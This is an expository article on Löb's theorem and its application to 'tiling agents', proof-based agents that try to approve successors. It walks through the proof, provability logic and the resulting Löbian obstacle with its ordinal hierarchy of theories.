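# Löb's theorem and tiling agents: what it rules out, what it makes possible, and what changes without it

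## Agents that build successors, and the logic used to describe them

An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its successor is either another agent that it builds or the later version of itself that it creates by rewriting its own program. An agent tiles if it approves successors that keep its design and goals. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Tiling agents theory*, which compares a line of such successors to repeating tiles on a plane. The subject belongs to mathematical logic as much as to the study of artificial intelligence, because whether the simplest kind of agent tiles depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

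An agent that builds a successor faces a practical problem of delegation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what is hard about agents that are part of the world they act on. It describes the first agent as having all the power, because it decides what successor to make, and the successor as also having all the power, because it is much more intelligent. An agent that merely learns over time faces the same difficulty, since its later self will reason with knowledge that its present self lacks. In both cases, the agent must judge the later agent before that agent has done anything.

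The Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, also requires an agent to approve a successor by general reasoning about its design, without predicting its particular actions. If the agent could calculate every action in advance, it would hardly need the successor. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* illustrates the principle with the chess computer Deep Blue. The programmers did not know which moves Deep Blue would play against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and they concluded from this that it would play to win, and play well. In a logical setting, the principle restricts what the agent may prove before approving the successor. The agent may prove that every action the successor takes has a certain property, but it may not first establish which action that will be. Fallenstein and Soares argue in *Vingean Reflection* that this matters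 because an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself has to stay reliable even when those versions are far more intelligent than it is.

### An agent that acts on proofs

Most of the early work studies a crude agent with a goal G that is either met or not met. The agent is a satisficer, which means it accepts any action that achieves G and does not look for a better one. It is also a proof-based agent, so it takes an action only when it has proved from its axioms that the action achieves G. Suppose G is "the door is shut by midnight" and the axioms describe the wiring of the house. The agent presses a button once it has proved from these axioms that pressing the button shuts the door in time. If it finds no such proof, it does nothing.

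No real agent that learns about the world through sensors can work like this, because it would have to wait for certainty before acting. But the simplification isolates the question of trust. A short entry on tiling agents on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work first appeared, describes trust in this setting as a formal proof that whatever later agents conclude will be true. If the agent's axioms are true, it never acts wrongly, and a successor with the same axioms and rule of action should be just as safe.

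By reading the successor's program, the agent can prove that every action the successor takes comes with a proof that the action achieves G. But it needs to prove that every action the successor takes achieves G. The difficulty is in getting from the first statement to the second, and explaining why this step is difficult requires a little logic.

### Provable and true

A formal theory consists of a language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving further sentences, all precise enough for a machine to check whether a text is a proof. A typical rule lets us derive "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover counting, addition and multiplication, and they include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has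 it. PA proves particular facts such as 2 + 2 = 4 and general ones such as x + y = y + x. T will stand for the base theory, the formal theory in which an agent reasons. It is usually at least as strong as PA.

PA has no vocabulary for sentences or proofs, but numbers can stand in for them. Suppose the symbols "0", "=" and "1" have the codes 1, 2 and 3. The string "0 = 1" then gets the number 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2250, and anyone can recover the string by factoring. A proof is a list of strings, so it gets a number in the same way. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, which PA can carry out. So for any sentence x, □x ("x is provable in T") is an ordinary, though very long, sentence of arithmetic. It means that some number codes a proof of x.

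A proof of x is a derivation that ends in x, while a proof of □x is a derivation that ends in the statement that a derivation of x exists. x is true if the numbers are as x describes them, whether or not anyone can derive it. Turning a proof of x into a proof of □x is routine, because coding the proof and checking it proves that a proof of x exists. The reverse is not routine, even in practice. The mathematician Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that the proof of x might be astronomically long while the proof of □x is quite short.

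Weaver also gives the plainest illustration of the gap's effect. A machine M may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. To save effort, it builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and sends an alert when it finds a proof of A. From the alert, M can conclude □A, that A is provable, but it still may not act, because it needs A itself. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though □A already implies that the check will succeed. To skip the check, M would need the sentence "if □A, then A", which it cannot supply.

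### Soundness, consistency and the standard model

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. For theories like PA, this is equivalent to not proving 0 = 1. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. "True" here means true in the standard model, the ordinary natural numbers, each of which can be reached by counting up from 0. A model of a theory is any structure in which all the theory's axioms hold. Theories like PA also have non-standard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number.

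The soundness schema is the collection of all sentences □x → x, which together express that whatever the theory T proves is true. No single sentence of T can express this, because the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. T can prove some members of the schema. For example, it proves □(2 + 2 = 4) → 2 + 2 = 4 because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. But T also proves that 0 and 1 differ, so the member □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1". Consistency is therefore, as Weaver notes, a special case of soundness. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove every member of the schema.

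The case for the soundness of PA is short. Weaver's *The liar paradox is a real problem* (2017) gives the argument that if the axioms are true of the natural numbers and the rules preserve truth, then by induction on the length of a derivation every theorem is true, and so 0 = 1 is not a theorem. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) uses the model instead. The natural numbers satisfy all the axioms, so a contradiction in PA would mean that they both have and lack some property. Both arguments are good mathematics, but neither can be carried out inside PA, because they need a general notion of truth for arithmetic, and defining one takes stronger resources than PA contains. A stronger theory can define this notion and prove PA sound, but it cannot prove its own soundness, just as PA cannot.

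Soundness implies consistency, but the converse fails. One example is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent, meaning that some number codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1. *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) restates Gödel's result that PA, being consistent, does not prove the formula that expresses its consistency. Adding the negation of a formula that a theory does not prove never produces a contradiction, so the enlarged theory is consistent, even though its new axiom is false. The theory proves of each particular number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and also proves that some number does. These results do not produce a contradiction, because a finite derivation cannot combine the separate proofs for all the numbers. Only non-standard models satisfy the theory, and in them a non-standard element satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1.

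An agent that reasoned in this theory could fail at its goal without ever contradicting itself. Imagine a program that checks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops when it finds the code of a proof in PA of 0 = 1. The theory proves that the program stops, so an agent whose goal was "this program stops" would start it and wait for ever. A consistent theory that contains PA cannot make the opposite mistake of wrongly proving that a search never ends. The search would in fact end after finitely many steps, and the theory could prove this by a finite calculation, which would make it inconsistent. Consistency therefore protects an agent against false claims that something will never happen, at least when a calculation can recognise the event, but not against false claims that something will eventually happen.

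### Weaver's puzzle and the 2013 draft

The problem of self-endorsement arose in the philosophy of mathematics before anyone connected it to successors. Predicativism is the position that sets have to be "built up from below". In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, first posted in 2005, Weaver argued against the received view that an infinite ordinal called Γ₀ sharply limits what a predicativist can prove. He raised a general objection to such limits. Suppose we can show that a rational reasoner would accept every statement in some set. The reasoner should be able to see this too, and then go beyond the set, for instance by asserting that it is consistent. So the set did not contain everything the reasoner would accept.

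Weaver considered several ways to avoid this conclusion. The reasoner might be a finitist, who does not recognise an infinite set of statements as a legitimate object. The language might be unable to express that the set is consistent. Or the reasoner might see that each statement has a proof he would accept, yet be unable to accept them all on that basis. Weaver found it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would prevent this last step.

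A reasoner whose beliefs are the theorems of a fixed, consistent formal theory T can know that it would accept each statement in a certain set, yet be unable to accept them all together. Weaver's 2013 paper contains the proof. Let A(g) be the statement "the number g does not code a proof in T of 0 = 1", and let □A(g) mean that A(g) is provable in T. T proves "for every g, □A(g)" by considering two cases. If g does not code such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so A(g) is provable. If g does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). But if T could also prove "for every g, A(g)", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

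The decisive document applying the puzzle to machines was a draft by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, dated June 2013 in the list of posts on LessWrong's *Tiling agents* page. Logicians had long been used to the fact that a theory cannot prove its own soundness. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff observed that this fact, in Weaver's words, "carries a sharper sting" when a machine may act only under exactly defined conditions. Weaver wrote his response after a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind most of the early research. He proposed replacing provability with assertibility, a looser notion of being entitled to assert something. He has continued this work in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver 2025), which proves the consistency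 of a system that combines assertibility with a truth predicate.

Others have since moved away from agents that need proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define tiling more broadly, as agents maintaining their properties over time, and sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility. But Nada Amin argued in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) that progress in software verification and large language models makes it worth requiring again that a system's changes to itself come with proofs.

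### Löb's theorem in words

Gödel's theorem shows that a consistent theory T cannot prove one member of the soundness schema. Löb's theorem covers every member by showing that if T proves □x → x, then T proves x. Demski and Garrabrant write this as □(□P → P) → □P. A consistent theory therefore never proves "if this is provable, then it is true" for a sentence it cannot decide. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability, and needs only a few properties of □.

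The theorem is a barrier for the agent at the start of this section. The agent knows that its successor will press the button only after proving that this shuts the door, and it would like to conclude that the door will be shut. But it can infer this from the existence of a proof only if it could already have proved it directly, and the point of building a successor was to avoid having to do that.

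The theorem can also make proofs easier. To prove x in T, one can assume □x, derive x from it, and then drop the assumption. Two programs can reach agreement this way if each cooperates on finding a proof that the other will cooperate. Patrick LaVictoire, in an introduction to the subject quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), traces the theorem's many appearances in this research to one kind of self-reference, which arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe. The theorem can also lead an agent to a bad choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants only money and can take either five dollars or ten. Given enough time to search for proofs, it proves by Löb's theorem that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, so it takes the five.

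## How Löb's theorem is proved and what each step needs

Löb's theorem has two forms. The first is the rule that T proves x whenever it proves □x → x, which we prove from outside T. The second is the formula □(□x → x) → □x, which expresses the same fact in T's own language and which T proves for every sentence x.

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, set out to answer a narrower question posed by the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that a consistent T does not prove it. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, meaning that T proves H ↔ □H. The answer is not obvious, because H is true if T proves it and false if T does not, and neither possibility looks incoherent. Löb's theorem implies that T proves H, since □H → H is one half of the equivalence. Löb's first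 draft dealt only with this sentence, and his referee suggested the general theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) identifies the referee as Henkin himself.

### The three Löb conditions

The proof never looks inside a derivation. It needs only three properties of □, which logicians now call the Löb conditions:

- Necessitation: if T proves x, then T proves □x.
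- Distribution: T proves □(x → y) → (□x → □y).
- Provable provability: T proves □x → □□x.

In *A note on derivability conditions*, Kurahashi (2019) credits necessitation and distribution to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, and provable provability to Löb. Necessitation only requires coding a proof of x and checking it. It applies only to sentences that T proves, so it does not give x → □x, which would mean that every truth is provable. Distribution holds because a proof of x → y, followed by a proof of x and then the line y, is a proof of y, and T can verify that this always works.

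Provable provability is necessitation carried out inside T. T must prove that whenever a number codes a proof of x, this fact is itself provable in T. The argument has to cover an arbitrary proof rather than a particular one, and it needs some induction. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) notes that the condition may fail in Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory with no induction axioms.

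Properties other than provability also meet the conditions. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) points out that one such property is "x = x", which every sentence has. Löb's theorem applies to any property of sentences that meets the conditions, even if it has nothing to do with proof. The theorem might therefore apply to an agent's beliefs even if the agent does not form them by searching for proofs.

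### The diagonal lemma

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to its own provability, and the diagonal lemma provides one. For any property C that T's language can express, there is a sentence B such that T proves "B if and only if the code of B has property C".

Löb constructs the required sentence directly. Let s(m, n) be the code of the expression obtained by replacing every occurrence of the variable a with the number n in the expression with code m. Computing s is mechanical, so T's language can express it. Let f be the code of the formula "if the sentence with code s(a, a) is provable, then x". Replacing a with f in this formula gives the sentence L, "if the sentence with code s(f, f) is provable, then x". Since L comes from replacing a with f in the formula with code f, its own code is s(f, f). L therefore refers to itself by describing how to compute its own code. T can do this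 computation, so it proves L ↔ (□L → x).

### The proof line by line

Suppose T proves □x → x. Then every line below is a theorem of T. The order follows Graham Priest's presentation in Inference (2021), with small changes.

| Line | Sentence | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □x → x | the assumption |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → x) | diagonal lemma |
| 3 | L → (□L → x) | one half of line 2 |
| 4 | □(L → (□L → x)) | necessitation on line 3 |
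| 5 | □L → □(□L → x) | distribution on line 4 |
| 6 | □(□L → x) → (□□L → □x) | distribution |
| 7 | □L → (□□L → □x) | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □L → □□L | provable provability |
| 9 | □L → (□L → □x) | lines 7 and 8; □L is now a condition twice |
| 10 | □L → □x | **contraction** on line 9 |
| 11 | □L → x | lines 10 and 1 |
| 12 | L | line 11 and the other half of line 2 |
| 13 | □L | necessitation on line 12 |
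| 14 | x | lines 11 and 13 |

Lines 3 to 10 formalise a short argument. Suppose L has a proof. Then T also proves that L has a proof. Since L is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then x", T can combine the two and prove x. Hence if L is provable, so is x. The proof uses the assumption only at line 11, to get from "x is provable" to "x".

The argument uses the supposition □L twice, once to get a proof of the conditional □L → x and once, through line 8, to get a proof of that conditional's first half, □L. Line 9 records both uses, and line 10 merges them by contraction, the rule that lets one assumption be used more than once. Ordinary logic allows contraction, but some logics let each assumption be used only once. Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2016), in *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, show that Gödel's argument needs contraction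 only for sentences that begin with □. The proof above fits this, because it contracts only □L. It also uses line 11 twice, in lines 12 and 14, but line 11 is a theorem, so we could prove it again for the second use.

Line 10, □L → □x, does not depend on the assumption in line 1, so it also helps prove the formula version of the theorem, □(□x → x) → □x. By line 10, □x → x implies □L → x, which implies L by the diagonal lemma. So T proves (□x → x) → L. Necessitation and distribution turn this into □(□x → x) → □L, and the formula version follows by line 10.

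### The Santa Claus argument

The proof closely resembles Curry's paradox, a fallacious argument that can establish anything. The Open Logic Project's free logic textbook uses it to prove that Santa Claus exists. Let k be the sentence "If k is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that k is true. Then, by the definition of k, if k is true, Santa Claus exists. Since k is true by supposition, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if k is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is k itself, so k is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

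Löb printed a version of this paradox at the end of his paper, again at Henkin's suggestion, and remarked that it does not use the word "not". The paradox uses the supposition that k is true twice, just as the formal proof uses □L twice. But the paradox also moves freely between "k is true" and k, which the formal proof cannot do in T because T's language cannot define "k is true".

Sevilla Molina's *Proof of Löb's theorem* replaces truth with provability and considers the sentence S, "If S is provable, then I am Santa Claus". Necessitation still lets us go from a sentence to its provability, provided we have proved the sentence, but S no longer follows automatically from "S is provable". Lines 3 to 10 don't use that second inference, because they conclude only that x is provable. Concluding x itself requires □x → x. If T does not prove that Santa Claus exists, then by Löb's theorem it does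 not prove this conditional either, and the argument stops at line 10. Applied to provability, the reasoning therefore produces a theorem identifying which instances of the soundness schema T can prove, rather than the absurdity it produces for truth.

Priest finds this standard account unsatisfying. The usual remedy for Curry's paradox is to deny that "k is true if and only if k" holds for every sentence. But if T is sound, every sentence □x → x is true, even though T fails to prove some of them. Priest argues in Inference that an axiom system for arithmetic should capture such truths, and that the rules of logic should change to allow it. This argument is weaker for someone who keeps ordinary logic, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem already shows that no consistent system of this kind proves every truth of arithmetic. T's failure to prove some instances of the soundness schema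 is an example of that general limit.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which x is a contradiction ⊥, such as 0 = 1. In this case □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent, so if T proves its own consistency, then T proves a contradiction. The sentence L becomes equivalent to "L is not provable", which is Gödel's original self-referential sentence.

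*On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) makes the same substitution in the formula version and gets □¬□⊥ → □⊥. So T itself proves that if T is consistent, T does not prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □x → x but does not prove x. Then T with the added axiom ¬x is consistent. This enlarged theory proves ¬□x, because it has both □x → x and ¬x. But "T does not prove x" is equivalent to "T with ¬x added is consistent", so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's theorem.

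Kurahashi cautions that "consistency" could mean that 0 ≠ 0 is not provable, that no sentence is provable together with its negation, or that at least one sentence is not provable. These are equivalent for the usual □, but they can differ for other formulas that satisfy the Löb conditions. The Löb conditions are enough to guarantee that a consistent T does not prove that 0 ≠ 0 is unprovable, but not that T fails to prove the weaker claim that some sentence is unprovable.

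### Trust in x and belief in x

The formula version of Löb's theorem has a simple converse. The sentence x → (□x → x) is a truth of logic, so necessitation and distribution give □x → □(□x → x). Together the two directions yield:

□(□x → x) ↔ □x

If □ means "the agent believes", the left side becomes "the agent believes that if it believes x, then x is true", which is self-trust about x. The right side becomes "the agent believes x". The equivalence means that the agent trusts its own judgement about x exactly when it already believes x.

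Suppose an agent has not yet worked out whether a bridge will hold. We might want it to accept in advance that if it concludes the bridge will hold, the bridge will hold, and that if it concludes the bridge will not hold, the bridge will not hold. By Löb's theorem, accepting the first conditional commits the agent to believing that the bridge will hold, and accepting the second commits it to believing that the bridge will not. An agent that accepts both conditionals for an open question therefore has contradictory beliefs.

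### Provability logic and its models

Provability logic, called GL after Gödel and Löb, is a logic of □ that leaves out the details of arithmetic. Its sentences are built from sentence letters, the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are the truths of propositional logic, distribution and Löb's formula □(□x → x) → □x. Its rules are necessitation and the inference from A and A → B to B. Provable provability follows from these axioms and rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains.

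Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula if and only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves every sentence we get by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences and □ with "provable in PA". An algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula, although no algorithm can decide provability for all sentences of PA.

GL can also eliminate the self-reference from L. In 1975, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that whenever a self-referential sentence mentions itself only inside □, GL proves it equivalent to a sentence that does not mention itself. For L, which is "if L is provable, then x", that sentence is □x → x, the conditional that expresses trust in x.

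We can test formulas of GL on small diagrams. A model consists of worlds, arrows between some of them, and a list of the letters true at each world. □x is true at a world if x is true at every world its arrows lead to. If no arrows leave a world, □x is true there for every x, even ⊥. Such a world corresponds to the non-standard models in which a theory counts as inconsistent. For GL, the arrows must be transitive, meaning that if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, an arrow also leads from u to w. There must also be no endless path u → v → w → … along the arrows, called an infinite ascending chain.

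These two requirements make Löb's formula true at every world. Suppose it fails at u, so that □(□x → x) is true there and □x is false. Then an arrow leads from u to a world v where x is false. Since □x → x is true at v, □x must be false at v as well, so an arrow leads from v to a world w where x is false. By transitivity an arrow also leads from u to w, so the same reasoning applies at w and at each world reached after it. This produces an infinite chain, which the second requirement rules out.

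A model with two worlds shows how a finite chain keeps Löb's formula, □(□x → x) → □x, true. Suppose an arrow leads from u to v, no arrow leaves v, and x is false at both worlds. At v, □x is true because no arrow leaves v, but x is false, so □x → x is false. Hence □(□x → x) is false at u, and Löb's formula is true there because its first half is false.

Now take a single world u with an arrow to itself, and let x be false there. This allows the infinite chain u → u → u → …. Because the arrow leads to a world where x is false, □x is false at u. So □x → x is true at u, and since the arrow reaches only u, □(□x → x) is true there too. Löb's formula therefore fails, because □(□x → x) is true and □x is false. For every sentence y, both □y → y and □(□y → y) are true at u. In the belief reading, the agent trusts itself about everything without believing everything.

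The one-world model satisfies all three Löb conditions, so these conditions alone do not prove Löb's theorem. The model cannot contain the sentence L, because □L has the same truth value as L at this world and x is false, so L would have to be true exactly when it is false. Many logics of knowledge take □x → x as an axiom, since whatever someone knows is true. They can do so consistently as long as L cannot be constructed in their language.

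### The ingredients

A version of Gödel's second theorem often still holds when one of the conditions is weakened, so the obstacle to self-trust may remain. Kurahashi describes conditions without distribution under which T may prove that 0 ≠ 0 is unprovable but still cannot prove that no sentence is provable together with its negation. *Provability interpretation of non-normal modal logics having neighborhood semantics* (2025) also obtains versions of the theorem from conditions weaker than distribution. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* cites a result by the logician Robert Jeroslow, who removed the need for provable provability by altering the consistency formula so that necessitation and distribution were enough. Dropping contraction, however, can make the second theorem fail, as it does in a small logic built by Beklemishev and Shamkanov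 that keeps the Löb conditions and self-referential sentences.

| Ingredient | Lines | How one might question it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | 4, 13 | Every formula that correctly picks out T's theorems satisfies it, as Kurahashi notes, so rejecting it means giving □ another meaning. |
| Distribution | 5, 6 | Under an unusual definition of proof, proofs of x → y and x may not combine into a proof of y. |
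| Provable provability | 8 | A theory with too little induction may be unable to show in general that checking a proof succeeds. |
| Diagonal lemma | 2 | A language may be too weak to construct L; Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem, does not need L. |
| Contraction | 10 | A logic may limit how often a derivation can use the same assumption. |

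## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot approve an equal successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft describes a parent agent, A1, deciding whether to build a successor, A0. Both are proof-based agents with the same goal G. According to the draft's abstract, the difficulty arises when the formalism is built "in the most straightforward way", which means giving A1 and A0 the same theory T and the same rule of action.

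### From "A0 proved it" to "it is true"

A0 might search for a proof, find none and do nothing. A1 therefore cannot expect to prove that building A0 achieves G. It can try to prove the weaker claim that building A0 leads to "G or no change", which we will call C. If building A0 uses up nothing of value, C is good enough, because building A0 might achieve G and cannot make things worse.

Let a be the sentence "A0 takes this action", for some action open to A0. A0's rule is to take the action only after proving in T that a → C. By reading A0's program, A1 can prove in T, for every such action:

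a → □(a → C)

What A1 wants is a → C. It could get there if it also had:

□(a → C) → (a → C)

Suppose A0 takes the action. By the first formula, T proves a → C. By the second, a → C is true. Since A0 takes the action, C follows.

The second formula is the soundness schema □x → x with x replaced by a → C. By Löb's theorem, T proves this formula only if T proves a → C itself. So A1 can rely on A0's proof about an action only if A1 could have proved the same thing without A0. A1 would have to be able to prove this for every action A0 might take, which a parent should not have to do under the Vingean principle.

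A1 cannot derive a → C from the first formula in any other way either. A model of provability logic with a single world and no arrows shows this. Let a be true and C false in that world, so that a → C fails. Since no arrow leaves the world, □(a → C) is true, and so the first formula holds. In a world like this every statement has a proof, including the claim that a disastrous action is harmless, so A0's rule permits that action. To exclude this case, A1 would have to prove that T is consistent.

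None of this makes A0 dangerous. Anyone who accepts that T is sound can see that A0 never acts wrongly, but A1 reasons in T and so can't assume that T is sound. A1 has the same problem with its own later self, which will also act on proofs that A1 has not yet seen.

### The two registers

In a small example of the problem, two registers in a computer's memory each hold a number. The reward is 20 if the registers end up holding two numbers with sum 8 and product 12, 0 if nobody changes them, and −1000 for any other change. A0 will write m and n only after proving in T that m + n = 8 and m × n = 12. A1 has to decide whether to build A0 before it knows what A0 will write.

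The answer is 2 and 6, which takes a few seconds to find. This easy problem stands in for one that the successor can solve and the parent cannot.

A1 can prove that if A0 writes m and n, then T proves that they have the right sum and product. To conclude that the reward will be at least 0, it needs the following for all m and n:

□(m + n = 8 and m × n = 12) → (m + n = 8 and m × n = 12)

For the pair 0 and 0, the part after the arrow is false, so the formula, like □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent. If T is consistent, it does not prove this. The same is true for every other wrong pair. For 2 and 6, T proves the formula because it proves 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12.

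A1 can prove from A0's rule only that the reward will be 20, 0 or −1000, so it leaves the registers alone and gets 0. An agent that weighed probabilities and expected A0 to write something would build A0 if it put the chance of a wrong entry below about 2 per cent, the point at which the expected loss from a wrong entry (−1000) equals the expected gain from a correct one (20). But A1 acts only on proofs, and agents with probabilistic beliefs have their own difficulties with self-trust.

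In an example this small, A1 has two other options. It could run A0's search in advance and see that A0 will write 2 and 6, but then it would have solved the problem itself. Or it could make A0 add and multiply the two numbers just before writing them, and stop if either result is wrong. A1 can prove that an A0 with this check never writes a wrong pair, and the proof does not depend on T being consistent.

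This kind of check works whenever the agent can calculate, before acting, whether the result will be good. It does not work for a goal such as "the door stays shut for ever", because no calculation made today can settle whether an action will achieve that. It also does not work when A0's action is to build another agent, because that agent has not yet acted.

### Ever weaker successors

A1 can approve A0 if A1 reasons in a stronger theory, T+1, which is T plus axioms expressing that whatever T proves is true. A1 has to cover all of A0's possible actions at once, so the axioms need a general form. For each property A that T's language can express, T+1 contains the axiom "for every n, if T proves A(n), then A(n)". If T is sound, these axioms are true, so T+1 is also sound.

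When A1 reasons in T+1 and A0 reasons in T, the argument about the registers works. A1 proves that A0 will write a correct pair or nothing, so it builds A0. For this task, adding only the axiom that T is consistent to T would be enough for A1, because T can refute every wrong sum by calculation. A1 needs the stronger axioms of T+1 for goals that no calculation can check.

Löb's theorem applies to T+1 just as it applies to T, so an agent that reasons in T+1 cannot approve a successor that also reasons in T+1. Approving that successor requires T+2, which adds the soundness of T+1. T+3 then adds the soundness of T+2, and so on. T+ω contains the axioms of all these theories, where ω is the first infinite ordinal, the position after all the finite ones. The sequence continues beyond it with T+(ω+1).

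| Parent's theory | Successors in this hierarchy that the parent can approve |
|---|---|
| T | none |
| T+1 | those that reason in T |
| T+2 | those that reason in T+1 or T |
| T+ω | those that reason in T+n, for any finite n |
| T+(ω+1) | those that reason in T+ω or anything below it |

This is the Löbian obstacle: a proof-based agent can approve only successors whose theory is weaker than its own.

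An agent that starts from T+ω can have as long a finite line of descendants as it likes, but it must fix a maximum length when it builds the first one. If it gives its successor T+1,000,000, that successor can give the next one at most T+999,999, and the line ends with an agent that reasons in T. An agent that starts from T+(ω+ω) can drop to T+(ω+n), work down through n generations to T+ω, and then choose a second finite number. But every line of this kind ends, however high it starts, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

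A self-modifying agent would use up its levels quickly, because a small edit uses one level, just as a complete redesign does. At one edit per second, an agent that began with T+1,000,000 would reach T in less than twelve days. After that, it could not approve even a change to a comment in its own program if approval meant proving that the resulting agent would act well.

The successors also lose mathematical knowledge. Goodstein sequences show how much can depend on a single level. To build one, we write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written as sums of powers of 2. We then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We write the result in the same way with powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and takes more than 2^402,653,211 steps to reach 0.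 Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove this.

PA+1 can prove that the sequence from every starting number n reaches 0. PA proves this for each n separately, and PA can also prove the general fact that it has such a proof for every n. From that general fact, the new axioms of PA+1 allow the conclusion that the sequence from n reaches 0 for every n.

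The proof of Goodstein's theorem depends on the general form of the axioms. Adding the statement that PA is consistent to PA is not enough to prove the theorem, and neither is adding all the separate sentences □x → x. If PA proves x, then □x → x adds nothing, and if it doesn't, □x → x follows from the true statement that no number codes a proof of x. True statements of the form "no number passes this test" can make a theory stronger, but they don't allow PA to prove that a program always stops if its running time grows faster than that of every program PA could already prove always stops. Goodstein's theorem remains unprovable because the lengths of Goodstein sequences grow that fast.

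Suppose an agent's goal requires it to start a program that will later receive a number and compute that number's Goodstein sequence down to 0. A parent that reasons in PA+1 can prove that the program will finish for every number, and can start it. Its successor reasons in PA, so it can prove this for any particular number but not for all numbers at once. Because the successor does not yet know which number the program will receive, it does not start the program.

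### Simple repairs that fail

Some constructions avoid the descent, but they are more complicated than the repairs below, each of which runs into Löb's theorem at a different point.

T+1 asserts the soundness of T but not its own. A theory T* whose axioms assert the soundness of T* itself is inconsistent. We can write down such a theory because the diagonal lemma allows its axioms to refer to the whole list that contains them. But T* then proves □x → x for every x, where □ means provability in T*, so by Löb's theorem it proves every x, including 0 = 1. Two agents that reason in T* would approve each other, but they would also approve every other action.

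We could leave the axioms unchanged and add a rule of inference that lets an agent conclude x once it has proved □x. If T is sound, it proves □x only when x has a proof, so the rule produces no new theorems. The rule would still help the machine in Weaver's example, which could act on its assistant's alert without fetching the proof.

A1, however, has not proved □(a → C). It knows only that □(a → C) would hold if A0 took the action. To use this, A1 would have to suppose □x, apply the rule to infer x, and conclude that □x → x. If the rule permitted that, T would prove the whole soundness schema and become inconsistent. Necessitation likewise cannot be applied under a supposition. The rule covers only proofs that the agent already knows exist, but A1 needs to rely on proofs that A0 may or may not find later.

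**A lower standard of proof.** Let x be the sentence "this action leads to C". The original agents act when they have proved x. Suppose A1 instead accepts a proof of □x, which is again harmless if T is sound. A1 can then approve an A0 that keeps the original standard, because A1 can prove that A0 has proved x for every action it takes.

But this A0 does not have the same design as A1. If A0 also uses the lower standard, A1 can prove only □□x, and it needs □x. To close that gap, T would have to prove □□x → □x, which is another instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T already proves □x. A parent could accept one more box than its successor does, but the number of boxes would then fall by one in each generation, just as the theories did.

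Letting agents accept any finite number of boxes does not help. If an agent must prove a condition K before it acts, a parent that inspects an identical successor learns only that K is provable (□K), but it needs K itself. Changing K does not close this gap as long as the parent and successor use the same theory and the same rule.

### What a solution should provide

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff name four properties that they would like an agent's trust to have.

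- **Indefinitely tiling trust.** The agent can approve a line of successors that has no last member and in which nobody has to be weaker than its parent. The hierarchy T+n fails this test.
- **Reflectively coherent quantified belief.** If the agent believes that it would accept A(n) for each number n, it also accepts "for every n, A(n)". Weaver's puzzle about the consistency of T is a case where T lacks this property.
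- **Reflective trust.** The agent has self-trust, so it trusts its own conclusions before it has reached them.
- **Naturalistic trust.** The agent trusts reasoning that happens elsewhere in the world on the same grounds as its own, because its own reasoning is also a physical process in the world.

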